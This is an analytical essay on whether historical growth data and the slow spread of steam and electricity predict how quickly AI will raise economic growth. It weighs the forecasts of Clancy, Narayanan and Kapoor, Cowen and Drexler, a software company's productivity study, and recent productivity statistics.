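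The first graph would make almost any recent event look gradual, because its logarithmic scale counts back from 2050 and so gives the century from 1750 to 1850 the same width as the 4,000 years from 10,000 to 6000 BC. Hanson avoided this distortion in one of his own graphs by plotting growth rates against the size of the economy, which needs no reference date. He saw a rough staircase in which each step was a growth mode.

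Roodman's other evidence is that most of the actual figures fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of what his fitted model predicts. Only about a fifth of them would if the model had the right amount of randomness, so this result suggests that it has too much. A few very large surprises could produce this pattern by raising the estimate of randomness for every other period. It could also appear if the ancient figures are smoother than the true values were.

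Nobody measured world output before the last century or two, so De Long worked backwards from population estimates, using a simple relation between population growth and income per head that seems to hold in poor societies. Most of the economic growth curve is therefore based on population. The population figures also become very rough further back. Hanson's earliest, about ten thousand people two million years ago, comes from genetics, and his next is a single estimate for a span of half a million years, which he entered at the midpoint. An economy that boomed and collapsed several times between two such points would look the same as one that grew steadily.

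Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, examined whether this record supports a future explosion in growth. He found that the forecast of a model in which innovation drives acceleration depends on how one estimates a key parameter. With more recent data, the model may no longer predict that growth will accelerate towards infinity. After reading some of the history of agriculture, he also concluded that the model probably overstates how much innovation drove growth before modern times. A farming population can expand for centuries by clearing forest with the tools it already has, so its growth is little evidence of the returns to invention. Garfinkel concluded that there is less reason to expect an explosion than people might otherwise think.

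In an addendum he defended the rival reading as plausible. On this view the industrial revolution was a "phase transition" from one kind of economy to another, without thousands of years of acceleration leading up to it. Some evidence counts against this view. In the commonly used estimates, world population grew by about 0.09 per cent a year from 1000 to 1500, 0.18 per cent from 1500 to 1700 and 0.41 per cent from 1700 to 1820, so growth had begun to accelerate before Newcomen built his steam engine.

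The two readings support different forecasts. If a single curve is right, the growth rate should already be rising as the economy gets bigger. If the revolution was a break, the growth rate can stay flat for a long time and then jump, and AI Impacts adds that particular technologies may sometimes be enough to change the whole world economy. Growth in leading countries has been steady for more than a century, which fits the second reading much better. But that reading gives much less information about timing, because the date of a jump can't be worked out from the size of the economy and there are only one or two earlier breaks to learn from.

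### Clancy's comparison with ordinary years

The economist Matt Clancy thinks the Industrial Revolution is a misleading analogy for future growth. In *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?* (2026), he questions whether the jump in growth was as large as it appears. British output per head grew by about 0.07 per cent a year from 1252 to 1652 and by about 1.02 per cent from 1850 to 1913, roughly 15 times as fast. People use this ratio to argue that growth might rise tenfold again, which would mean around 20 per cent a year in a rich country.

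He argues that the two tenfold rises would look very different to the people living through them. At the start of the industrial revolution, single years with growth ten times the long-run average were relatively common, because ten times 0.07 per cent is only 0.7 per cent, which one good harvest could produce. Years with growth ten times the world's long-run average are much rarer today.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that annual growth before the industrial revolution followed a bell curve with an average of 0.07 per cent and a standard deviation, which measures how far a typical year is from the average, of 5 percentage points. Growth would then have exceeded 0.7 per cent in about 45 years out of 100. In a modern economy with an average of 2 per cent and a standard deviation of 2 points, a year of 20 per cent growth would be nine standard deviations above the average, which is too unlikely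 for anyone to see in their lifetime.

Clancy therefore measures Britain's acceleration during the industrial revolution in standard deviations of year-to-year growth and applies the same measure to the present. An acceleration like Britain's would raise growth in frontier economies, those with the most advanced technology, to about 2.8 per cent a year. This is well above their current rate but far below 20 per cent.

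Other benchmarks give very different answers for the same British history. The table starts from 1.7 per cent a year, Roodman's figure for the average growth of American output per head since 1820. Its second row uses the trends that Crafts and Mills found before and after 1822.

| Yardstick | Change in Britain | Growth after a similar change today |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio to growth in 1252–1652 | 14.6 times | about 25% |
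| Ratio to growth in 1707–1822 | 3.8 times | about 6.5% |
| Percentage points gained since 1252–1652 | 0.95 points | about 2.7% |
| Standard deviations of annual growth | – | 2.8% (Clancy) |

*The first three rows are arithmetic.*

The ratio is a poor measure when the starting growth rate is close to zero. It is 34 if medieval growth was 0.03 per cent and about 7 if it was 0.15 per cent, though that difference in growth would hardly have mattered to anyone alive then. Adding percentage points avoids this problem and gives nearly the same answer as Clancy's method.

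But the standard deviation also has a serious weakness. Much of the variation in a farming economy comes from harvests, and a good harvest is little evidence that the economy can grow at that rate for decades. The new development after 1850 was 63 years of growth averaging 1.02 per cent. Judging how unusual that was requires comparing it with other long averages instead of single years.

The comparison depends on whether the economy kept its gains. With the same invented standard deviation of 5 points, averages over 63 years would have a standard deviation of 5/√63, or 0.63 points, if every year's gain or loss was permanent. The actual rise of 0.95 points would then be 1.5 standard deviations, which is only moderately surprising. If each good harvest was instead followed by a normal one, the gains would cancel, and the standard deviation would be 5/63, or 0.08 points. The rise would then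 be 12 standard deviations, more unusual than a 20 per cent year today in the earlier example. Medieval England was presumably somewhere in between.

The late seventeenth century supports Clancy's case better. By Crafts and Mills's figures, output per head grew by 0.84 per cent a year from 1663 to 1707, so a person in 1710 might have remembered more than 40 years of growth not far below the Victorian rate. Although that growth did not last, people today have nothing comparable to remember, because no frontier economy has ever grown at anything like 20 per cent a year for 40 years.

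Clancy is therefore right about the reply to sceptics. Someone told in 1700 that growth would average 1 per cent had less reason to disbelieve it than someone told today that it will average 20 per cent. But they would have had good reason to doubt that such growth could last a century, since it would make people 2.8 times as rich, and the previous four centuries had made them only about a third richer. The figure of 2.8 per cent is best read as the result of one way of scaling the past, and it doesn't limit what a different technology could do.

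Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, also recommend thinking about levels of income. An economy that doubles in 15 years has grown by 4.7 per cent a year, and one that becomes ten times as rich in that time has grown by 16.6 per cent. They wrote six weeks after Clancy but were not replying to him, and they reason from how automation would affect production and spending. They regard 4 to 5 per cent as a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years and more than 10 per cent as extremely unlikely, although they stress that standard growth theory permits even an economy that doubles every year. Their baseline is above Clancy's 2.8 per cent, so someone can doubt explosive growth and still expect a second industrial revolution to bring faster growth than that.

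### Slow inventions in a faster economy

Steam added at most 0.02 percentage points a year to British growth before 1830, but growth in output per head was already rising, so much of the increase must have come from elsewhere. *Explosive growth from substitution* describes a study that attributes a large part of it to Britain's escape from dependence on land. Population, wages and capital all grew quickly from 1750. If people had kept producing in the old way, land would have become scarce and rents would have soared, but rents stayed close to flat. The likely reason is that coal replaced firewood, which reduced the need for forest land. The post also credits steam engines, but there were so few of them in 1800 that coal burned directly for heat probably mattered more at first.

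A simple calculation shows why slow diffusion and faster growth can go together. Growth that comes from new inventions is roughly

growth rate = n × h,

where n is the number of important inventions that begin to spread each year and h is the proportion by which each eventually raises output. The time an invention takes to spread does not appear. If an invention worth 10 per cent of output starts to spread every 20 years, growth settles at about 0.5 per cent a year, whether each one takes a decade to reach most users or takes 94 years, as steam did. If such inventions start to arrive every five years, growth eventually reaches 2 per cent, and each of them can still take 94 years.

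According to an *FRBSF Economic Letter* (2026) from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, scientists established the principles of electric power between the 1820s and the 1840s, most of a century before electric motors transformed factories. American output per head grew at a very steady average rate throughout that century because other inventions were also spreading slowly, each at a different stage.

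Slow diffusion does affect how abruptly growth can rise. When inventions begin to arrive more often, the growth rate rises only as the additional ones spread, so it follows the same S-shaped curve. If they spread as steam did, the growth rate would take 94 years to go from a tenth of its eventual rise to nine tenths. This agrees with the gradual acceleration that Crafts and other historians find in Britain, and it counts against expecting slow-spreading technologies to produce even a modest rise in growth suddenly.

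A very large rise in the rate of invention, by contrast, would greatly speed up growth before most potential users had adopted the new inventions. If inventions began to arrive a hundred times as often, growth would double once the first of the additional ones had reached 1 per cent of its eventual users, and would be about eleven times as fast once it had reached 10 per cent.

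## Whether AI will spread as slowly as steam and electricity

A big enough rise in the rate of invention would speed up growth even while most people were still using older methods. But most of the present dispute over AI is about how long firms will take to make good use of systems that already exist or soon will. The forecasters who expect this to take decades still consider AI important. They compare it with steam and electricity, and expect it to meet the same obstacles.

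### Why some forecasters expect decades

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University expect AI's large economic and social effects to take decades, because a new method has to pass through several stages before it changes how people work. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which they regard as transformative. Narayanan's World Bank slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate the stages with software. Researchers develop a method, such as large language models, and a company uses it to build a product, such as a code editor that writes parts of a program. Individuals then adopt the product and make simple applications with it. Organisations and habits adapt last, for instance when software becomes highly personalised.

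Each stage has its own speed limit. In a follow-up guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish users' learning, which is slow but fairly predictable, from changes to organisations and laws, which may need many people to agree. Air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it have become obvious. The historical cause of delay they rely on is therefore reorganisation, as in the electrified factories.

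They give safety as a second cause of slow adoption in work where mistakes are dangerous. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the essay, quotes their example of a program from the health software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

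Narayanan and Kapoor argue that benefits and harms come when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, and that many of the limits on deployment lie outside the technology. They think many readers will find this almost tautological, and it is easy to accept, but it doesn't show how long the process will take. The four stages could take four years or forty, so the forecast of "decades" needs separate evidence about how long each stage lasts.

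Robin Hanson reaches the same forecast in *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. GPT here stands for general purpose technology. He argues that steam, electricity and personal computers brought their benefits only after firms had reorganised their processes and built complementary capital. He compares the excitement about AI with the internet boom of the late 1990s. The internet did have large effects, but much later than enthusiasts had predicted, and mostly in the forms that economists familiar with earlier technologies had suggested. Hanson adds that he doesn't need to follow AI's technical details closely to see the pattern. This is a weak point, because those details help determine how much reorganisation AI needs.

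Jason Crawford, who writes the Roots of Progress newsletter, puts more weight on defects in the technology itself. Steam engines never became light enough for most farms, where heavy machines damage the soil, so those farms had to wait for tractors with internal combustion engines. Crawford guessed in 2024 that AI would take decades to spread too, partly because it was unreliable, had little memory and could barely plan.

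Some of those defects have since become less serious. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) and three colleagues accepted in the *AI as Normal Technology* newsletter that there was mounting evidence of AI agents working on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. Crawford's estimate now depends more on his other historical cause, the need to redesign whole systems around a new machine.

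The economist Tyler Cowen gives a longer list of reasons in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025). One is the cost disease, a pattern in which sectors with slow productivity growth take up a larger and larger share of the economy. If s is the share of the fast sectors, total productivity growth is roughly

s × (fast growth) + (1 − s) × (slow growth).

Suppose productivity grows by 5 per cent a year in the sectors that use AI well and by 0.5 per cent in the rest. If the fast sectors make up 40 per cent of the economy, overall productivity grows by 2.3 per cent. If their products then become so cheap that their share falls to 20 per cent, overall growth drops to 1.4 per cent, even though neither group of sectors has slowed. Cowen thinks that much of the slow group is governmental or subsidised and won't adopt AI quickly, and he points to university faculty meetings as evidence.

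Cowen also expects people to become the bottleneck. Ten times as many good ideas for drugs would not produce ten times as many drugs if regulators didn't approve them any faster. When people and AI systems have to work together, the least capable member may limit how fast the team works, and he thinks that member will soon be the human.

Cowen compares AI with electricity, which took roughly forty years to spread, though he expects AI to spread faster. He also points out that North American growth has usually stayed close to 2 per cent a year through enormous changes in technology, for reasons he can't fully explain. He guesses that AI will add half a percentage point a year to growth. Crafts estimates that steam added 0.38 points a year at its peak, so an economist can expect a slow AI transition and still expect AI to add more to growth than steam did. If growth would otherwise be 2 per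 cent a year, an extra half point would make the economy about 16 per cent larger after thirty years.

Surveys of AI researchers also imply a long wait between capability and full use, but the estimated length differs greatly between surveys. In the survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for the full automation of labour was 69 years after the median date for machines that outperform people at every task. A survey a year earlier had put the gap at 104 years. Nothing that happened in one year could have shown that adoption would take 35 years less, so these answers are poor evidence about how fast AI will be adopted.

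### Ways AI might avoid the old delays

Some people who know this history still expect AI to spread faster. Hanson quotes Andrew McAfee, who studies how technology changes business, as saying that generative AI will have quicker effects because it spreads over the internet and people can use it in ordinary language. Hanson replies that getting economic value from AI takes a lot more than that, and that many firms have found it hard.

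McAfee's first point deserves more weight than Hanson gives it. Factory owners had to wait for power stations, transmission lines and new machine tools, while a firm can start using an AI system the day it comes out. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant access has removed one step, but think it has probably made diffusion only slightly faster. The history of electricity suggests a larger effect, since energy-intensive factories with early access to cheap power reorganised within about a decade. If AI is like electricity without the wait for power, that decade is a better precedent for many firms than the four decades the whole country took.

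However, old software can limit AI much as old factory equipment limited electric motors. A bank's records may sit in programs that its staff have patched for thirty years, and an AI system that can't safely change those programs has to work with them as they are, much as a motor attached to the old line shafts did.

A more radical reply is that AI may do the work of integrating itself. An AI system might write the software that connects it to a firm's records, draft new procedures and train the staff, whereas a dynamo could not redraw a factory's floor plan. Second Thoughts suggests that AI might adapt itself to the job, while earlier technologies required people to restructure the job. Eric Drexler gives an example in *The Bypass Principle*, a January 2025 essay in his newsletter AI Prospects. Users and developers now hold long rounds of meetings to decide what a new program should do.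 AI systems could question all the users at once, track conflicts between their answers and suggest workable designs immediately. An analyst who interviews three people a week needs twenty weeks to interview sixty, while parallel interviews might take an afternoon.

But interviews capture only what people can put into words. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that much of the knowledge in an organisation is tacit, meaning that employees learned it by doing the work and nobody has written it down. An AI system could learn some of this as a new employee does, but only at the pace of the work. If it has to watch a firm close its annual accounts before it can do the same, it has to wait for the end of the year. It also can't settle a dispute between two departments over which of them will lose staff. Self-integration would therefore save much more time on analysis and programming than on gaining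 experience or reaching agreement.

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples gives the optimists some support. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models in ChatGPT, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of users tried them on a given day. Then GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, and use rose dramatically. At least part of the delay came from the product's design, which OpenAI could fix for everyone at once. Firms can't remove a delay in hospital procedures so easily, but low use doesn't always mean that people are slow to change their habits.

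AI might also spread through new firms replacing old ones, without the old ones having to change. If new firms built around AI started with 1 per cent of an industry's sales, and the ratio of their sales to the old firms' doubled every year, they would have half the market in less than seven years. If the ratio doubled only every four years, they would need about 27 years, so the industry's transition would take decades even though the new firms had used AI well from their first day.

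New companies can enter a market most easily where customers can judge the product and readily switch suppliers. Second Thoughts mentions companies that might ignore the rules, as Uber ignored taxi laws, but follows Narayanan and Kapoor in answering that safety will still limit adoption, through existing law, new regulation, customers' preferences and companies' fear of liability. A start-up that offers medical diagnoses without doctors may have lower costs than a hospital, but a serious lawsuit could end that advantage. Many of Cowen's slow sectors are also protected from replacement by new companies, because nobody can found a rival air traffic control service or easily compete with a ministry.

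### Drexler's bypass principle

Drexler combines several of these replies into what he calls the bypass principle, the idea that AI-driven change will often go round an obstacle instead of overcoming it. In his account, AI needn't match a programmer in every part of the job, because firms can divide the job, automate some parts and rearrange the rest. If an organisation resists change, a competitor that uses the same inputs and delivers the same outputs can replace it. Supply chains make this fairly easy, because customers care little about how a contractor works internally. Where relations between suppliers and customers are too rigid, a single firm can take over both sides of the relationship and automate them together.

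He also applies the idea to regulation. AI systems could design products that satisfy the rules from the start, and fill in the forms. Some new activities fall outside existing rules, and firms can move others to countries with different laws. Avoiding rules in these ways is plausible for accounting or animation, but much less so for a bridge or a surgical operation, which has to meet local rules. Governments can also extend their rules to cover activities that had avoided them.

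Drexler argues that critics are wrong to concentrate on the parts of a process that AI can't do. A production system that is 90 per cent automated could multiply the effect of human effort about tenfold, since people would supply one hour of work where they had supplied ten. The arithmetic is correct for labour, but elapsed time works differently. If AI speeds up a share p of a process by a factor k, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

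1 / (1 − p + p/k).

Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and six to test and approve. If AI makes discovery ten times as fast, the total falls from 10 years to 6.4, making the whole process about 1.6 times as fast. Even instant discovery would make it only about 1.7 times as fast. Going faster than that would require shortening testing and approval, which exist partly to protect patients.

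Drexler argues that people underestimate AI because existing obstacles are concrete and obvious, while ways round them are not. But each way round has its own obstacles, which are even harder to see until somebody tries it. Henry Ford's engineers could not have listed every difficulty of the moving assembly line in advance. Drexler's argument is a good reason to doubt a forecast that treats each present obstacle as permanent, but it doesn't show how long a way round will take. A forecaster who relies on it should name the particular way round they have in mind.

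Not every gain to a user adds to economic output, either. Narayanan and Kapoor think that in fields such as legal services and scientific research, competition may turn productivity gains into an arms race. If AI lets both sides in a lawsuit write ten times as many documents, each lawyer is more productive by one measure, but the court still decides one case.

Drexler's evidence that AI already helps with research is also thin. He cites a study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which researchers spent several days with an OpenAI model and reported "good to excellent" gains in productivity. Such impressions are unreliable, since some early studies of AI tools for programmers found little or no measurable effect even though the programmers felt positive about the tools.

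### Ten months to double output at one company

Programming is the best place to look for fast adoption because the work is already digital and programmers know how to automate things. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' productivity within twelve months. Productivity was measured by the number of merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a set of changes to a program that a developer submits for checking before it is merged into the main code.

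He and colleagues had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Early adopters of AI had submitted far more pull requests than other developers even before they adopted it, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI. They then adjusted for the change over the same months among coworkers whose use of AI had not changed. If an adopter went from 10 pull requests a month to 13 while those coworkers went from 10 to 11, the estimated effect would be 1.3 ÷ 1.1, or a gain of about 18 per cent. The comparison covered the 564 developers who had been active for at least three months, 113 of whom never adopted AI.

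Output hardly changed when the company announced the target. It rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI and kept rising as that person gained experience. The company came close to doubling its output per head only in April 2026, the tenth month. In a stricter comparison that removes anything affecting all developers in the same calendar month, the gain was about 1.5 times. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. The additional pull requests were larger than before, so developers had not just split their work into smaller pieces.

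This effect is much bigger than most earlier studies found. He and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which programmers finished isolated tasks 21 to 56 per cent faster, and another study in which experienced open-source programmers were 19 per cent slower with AI. The tools improved over this period, but the new study could not separate the effects of three successive generations of models, partly because the company's records don't show which model anyone used.

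These developers took most of a year to learn to use AI well, and they needed no new buildings. That counts strongly against the idea that every firm will need a generation to adapt. But He and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound, because the company was enthusiastic about AI and set no limit on spending on it. The developers also chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of AI from the effect of whatever led to those choices.

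The company's old code seems to have limited its gains, much as old factories did. Gains were largest in code collections created since 2022 and barely visible in older ones. Even this fairly young firm, whose oldest software dates from 2012, had enough old code to reduce its gains. Banks, insurers and governments have far more, which supports the view that newer organisations will gain first.

The faster flow of code also created a bottleneck in review. Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle, and within months automated review covered more of them than human review did. Human reviewers also increasingly approved code without comment. Drexler would call this a bypass, and it seems to have worked so far, since developers did not have to undo or repair changes more often than before.

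Any harm from skipping human review would take longer to appear. Code review also teaches programmers about one another's work, and they may find it harder to repair a system that few of them understand. A firm that skips human review could reverse the productivity J-curve, using up unrecorded knowledge instead of building it. Its measured productivity would then be overstated until something went wrong.

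A pull request is also several steps away from a sale. If writing code takes 40 per cent of the time it takes to get a new feature to customers, then by the formula above, doubling the speed of coding makes the whole process only 25 per cent faster. Managers also had a reason to raise this number once it became the target. The study is therefore good evidence that AI can change how programmers work within a year, but much weaker evidence about how much more a software company will produce.

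### AI in the national productivity figures

American output per hour has been growing faster recently, but the figures don't yet show that AI is the reason. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), a report on official figures published on 5 November, says that output per hour in businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. Output per hour has grown by 2.2 per cent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 per cent from 2007 to 2019.

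The rise in productivity growth from 1.5 to 2.2 per cent covers a period that began almost three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It also includes the pandemic, when many low-paid workers lost their jobs, which by itself raised average output per hour. If AI had recently added a lot to productivity, growth should have been faster in the last year than in the years before. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) reports growth of 2.1 per cent from the third quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026, slightly below the 2.2 per cent average since 2019.

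A single quarter is even less informative. The bureau revised its estimate for the second quarter of 2026 from 1.4 to 2.1 per cent, and that 0.7-point change is as large as the whole difference between the two periods. It is also larger than Cowen's half a point a year, which economists would need several years of data to detect. Even then, they would have to rule out other causes.

It is possible to estimate roughly how large AI's effect ought to be by now. AI's direct effect on output per hour is about

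share of working hours in which people use AI × gain in those hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study from August 2024 in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but in only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Its estimated effect on national productivity was a gain of 0.125 to 0.875 per cent, which implies a gain of 25 per cent in the hours when people used AI. The table shows the total gain if people used AI for more of their working hours and if the gain in those hours were larger.

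| Share of working hours with AI | Total gain if AI adds 25% | Total gain if AI adds 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 0.9% | 3.5% |
| 10% | 2.5% | 10% |
| 40% | 10% | 40% |

*Arithmetic only, for output per hour. These are one-time gains, not yearly growth rates.*

If the share of working hours in which people use AI rose by ten percentage points in five years, and the gain in output during those hours stayed at 25 per cent, AI would add half a percentage point a year to growth, the same as Cowen's guess. People would have to work in very different ways with AI for it to add two points a year for a decade. Even if they used it for 40 per cent of their hours, it would have to raise their output in those hours by more than half. The table leaves out new products and inventions AI might help create, which could matter more than faster work on existing tasks.

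Employment and total output had also changed little by the spring of 2026. In May, Kapoor and Narayanan cited the journalist Derek Thompson's argument that the economy looked much as it would with a normal general purpose technology. Growth was average, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and employment and wages were rising even in some occupations that had seemed easy to automate. These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI had already transformed the economy. They are what Hanson would expect, but they are also consistent with a forecast of rapid change from 2028.

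### What would count against slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor say that their forecast of slow diffusion doesn't depend on AI progress stopping, so neither a breakthrough nor a disappointing release should change anyone's confidence in it. This is consistent with the history of steam engines, which improved for more than a century while their effect on British growth was still small. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast covers economic change but not every kind of harm since, as they point out, an attacker can misuse a new capability without reorganising a company first.

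The view that AI will spread as slowly as steam and electricity could still be wrong, and a few measurements would help to test it. Surveys could track the share of working hours in which people use AI, instead of the share of people who have tried it. If the share of hours rose from a few per cent to 40 per cent within three or four years, and careful comparisons found large productivity gains in those hours, AI would be spreading far faster than electricity did in factories, where a similar rise took about two decades. A rise in the number of users alone would not be enough, because early growth can slow. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months but had apparently grown only to 200 million a year later.

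Researchers could also test self-integration directly by comparing firms that start using AI in different years. At the company that He and colleagues studied, output doubled only after developers had used AI for about nine months, with little gain on old code. If similar companies that start in 2027 double their output in a month, including on old code, then AI is doing work that people previously had to do. If they still need most of a year despite much better models, the delay probably comes from people and organisations.

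Evidence from sectors that adopt technology slowly would matter more than further gains in programming. Narayanan and Kapoor report that about 12 per cent of American doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent in 2023. Rapid growth in uses like this, or new AI-based firms taking a large share of health care, insurance or construction, would show that regulation and liability are weaker barriers than Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Growth confined to routine tasks, such as transcribing a doctor's notes, would be weaker evidence.

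Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI capable of improving itself would not remove the bottlenecks outside AI systems, but they concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if such AI is developed. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners reconsider their slower scenarios if AI systems automate more than half of AI research. Automation on that scale would be a reason to revise the forecast, but it would not be evidence that hospitals or builders had changed.

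Hanson suggests watching economy-wide growth and the share of people in work. Sustained growth in output per hour would be a more direct sign. If output per hour grew by more than 4 per cent a year for five years, and no recession had raised the average by cutting the least productive jobs, the comparison with steam and electricity would have failed as a guide to AI's pace. Growth of about 2.5 per cent would not settle the dispute, because both Cowen's slow transition and the early part of a fast one could produce it.
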